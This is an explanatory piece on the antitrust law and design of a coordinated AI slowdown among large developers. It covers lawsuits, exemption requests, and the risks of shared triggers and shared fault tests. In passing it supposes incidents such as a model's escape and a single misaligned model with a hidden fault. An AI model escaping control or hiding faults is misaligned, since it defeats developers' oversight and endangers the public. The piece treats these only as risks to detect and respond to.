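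On 18 September, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies illegally coordinated an AI slowdown that made the users' subscriptions less valuable (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). In November, the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That decision doesn't settle whether there was an agreement or whether it would have been illegal.

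Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

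Some antitrust specialists also think existing law is flexible enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

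Part of this disagreement is about different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and a developer that tells its rivals about a model's escape is doing something similar. Their statement does not cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development. Developers can therefore share information about incidents now, but promising to shut down similar models together carries more legal risk.

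The antitrust agencies could reduce the antitrust risk of joint pauses by issuing guidance that places them under the rule of reason, or the Justice Department could review a particular plan in advance. Neither step would prevent private lawsuits, although courts might find the agencies' view persuasive. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing law on joint research, offers only partial protection. Felstead considers a new statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If governments agreed on a limit and wrote it into law, companies would also avoid most of the antitrust problem.

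A shared safety standard can be anticompetitive. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers could do the same by agreeing to test for six weeks and no longer. An agreement should therefore set a minimum and leave each member free to take further precautions, such as testing for longer or halting a system sooner.

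### Outsiders, incumbents and wrong triggers

Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The tighter chip export controls that Amodei wants would make this less likely, but they would also give China less reason to join an agreement. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. An agreement between the US and China would probably have to offer China something in return for stopping, such as access to chips, subject to inspection.

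Members could also continue development in secret. Large training runs need scarce chips and big data centres, which EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) identifies as governments' main source of leverage. A small team working out a better training method is harder to detect. If an agreement covered only public releases, companies could keep improving their internal models and release several advances as soon as the pause ended. Embedded evaluators might notice such work if they could see research as well as finished models.

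Smaller companies worry instead that a few large companies would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to their doing so "behind an antitrust waiver". Expensive standards could keep newcomers out, and a pause would let overstretched companies concentrate on profits or hide that their progress had slowed. These suspicions are reasonable, but a company can profit from a pause that also makes the public safer. A pause that begins only after a confirmed incident, and ends when an outside body is satisfied, would protect incumbents less than a permanent limit on capability would.

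A shared trigger also creates a new common cause of failure, because if the members set it too high, none of them will stop in time. If five developers each set their own trigger, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of setting it too high, the probability that at least one does so is 67 per cent. A shared trigger with the same chance of error reduces that probability to 20 per cent, but any error then affects all five. If a single misaligned model is enough for a catastrophe, the shared trigger may still be safer.

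Agreeing to use the same test for faults is more dangerous than agreeing on the same trigger for a response. Suppose all five developers' models have the same hidden fault, and each developer's test has an even chance of finding it. If the tests are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one developer finds the fault and can warn the others. If they all use the same test, the chance is 50 per cent. Members of an agreement could therefore agree on how to respond to a confirmed fault while still testing for faults in different ways.

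Stopping every member when any one test raises an alarm would lead to more unnecessary stops. If each of five independent tests raises a false alarm 2 per cent of the time, about one round of testing in ten would stop every member without good reason. But because all the members would stop together, a two-week false alarm would cost each of them about $2 billion in profit, compared with $17 billion for a developer that stopped alone while a close rival continued.
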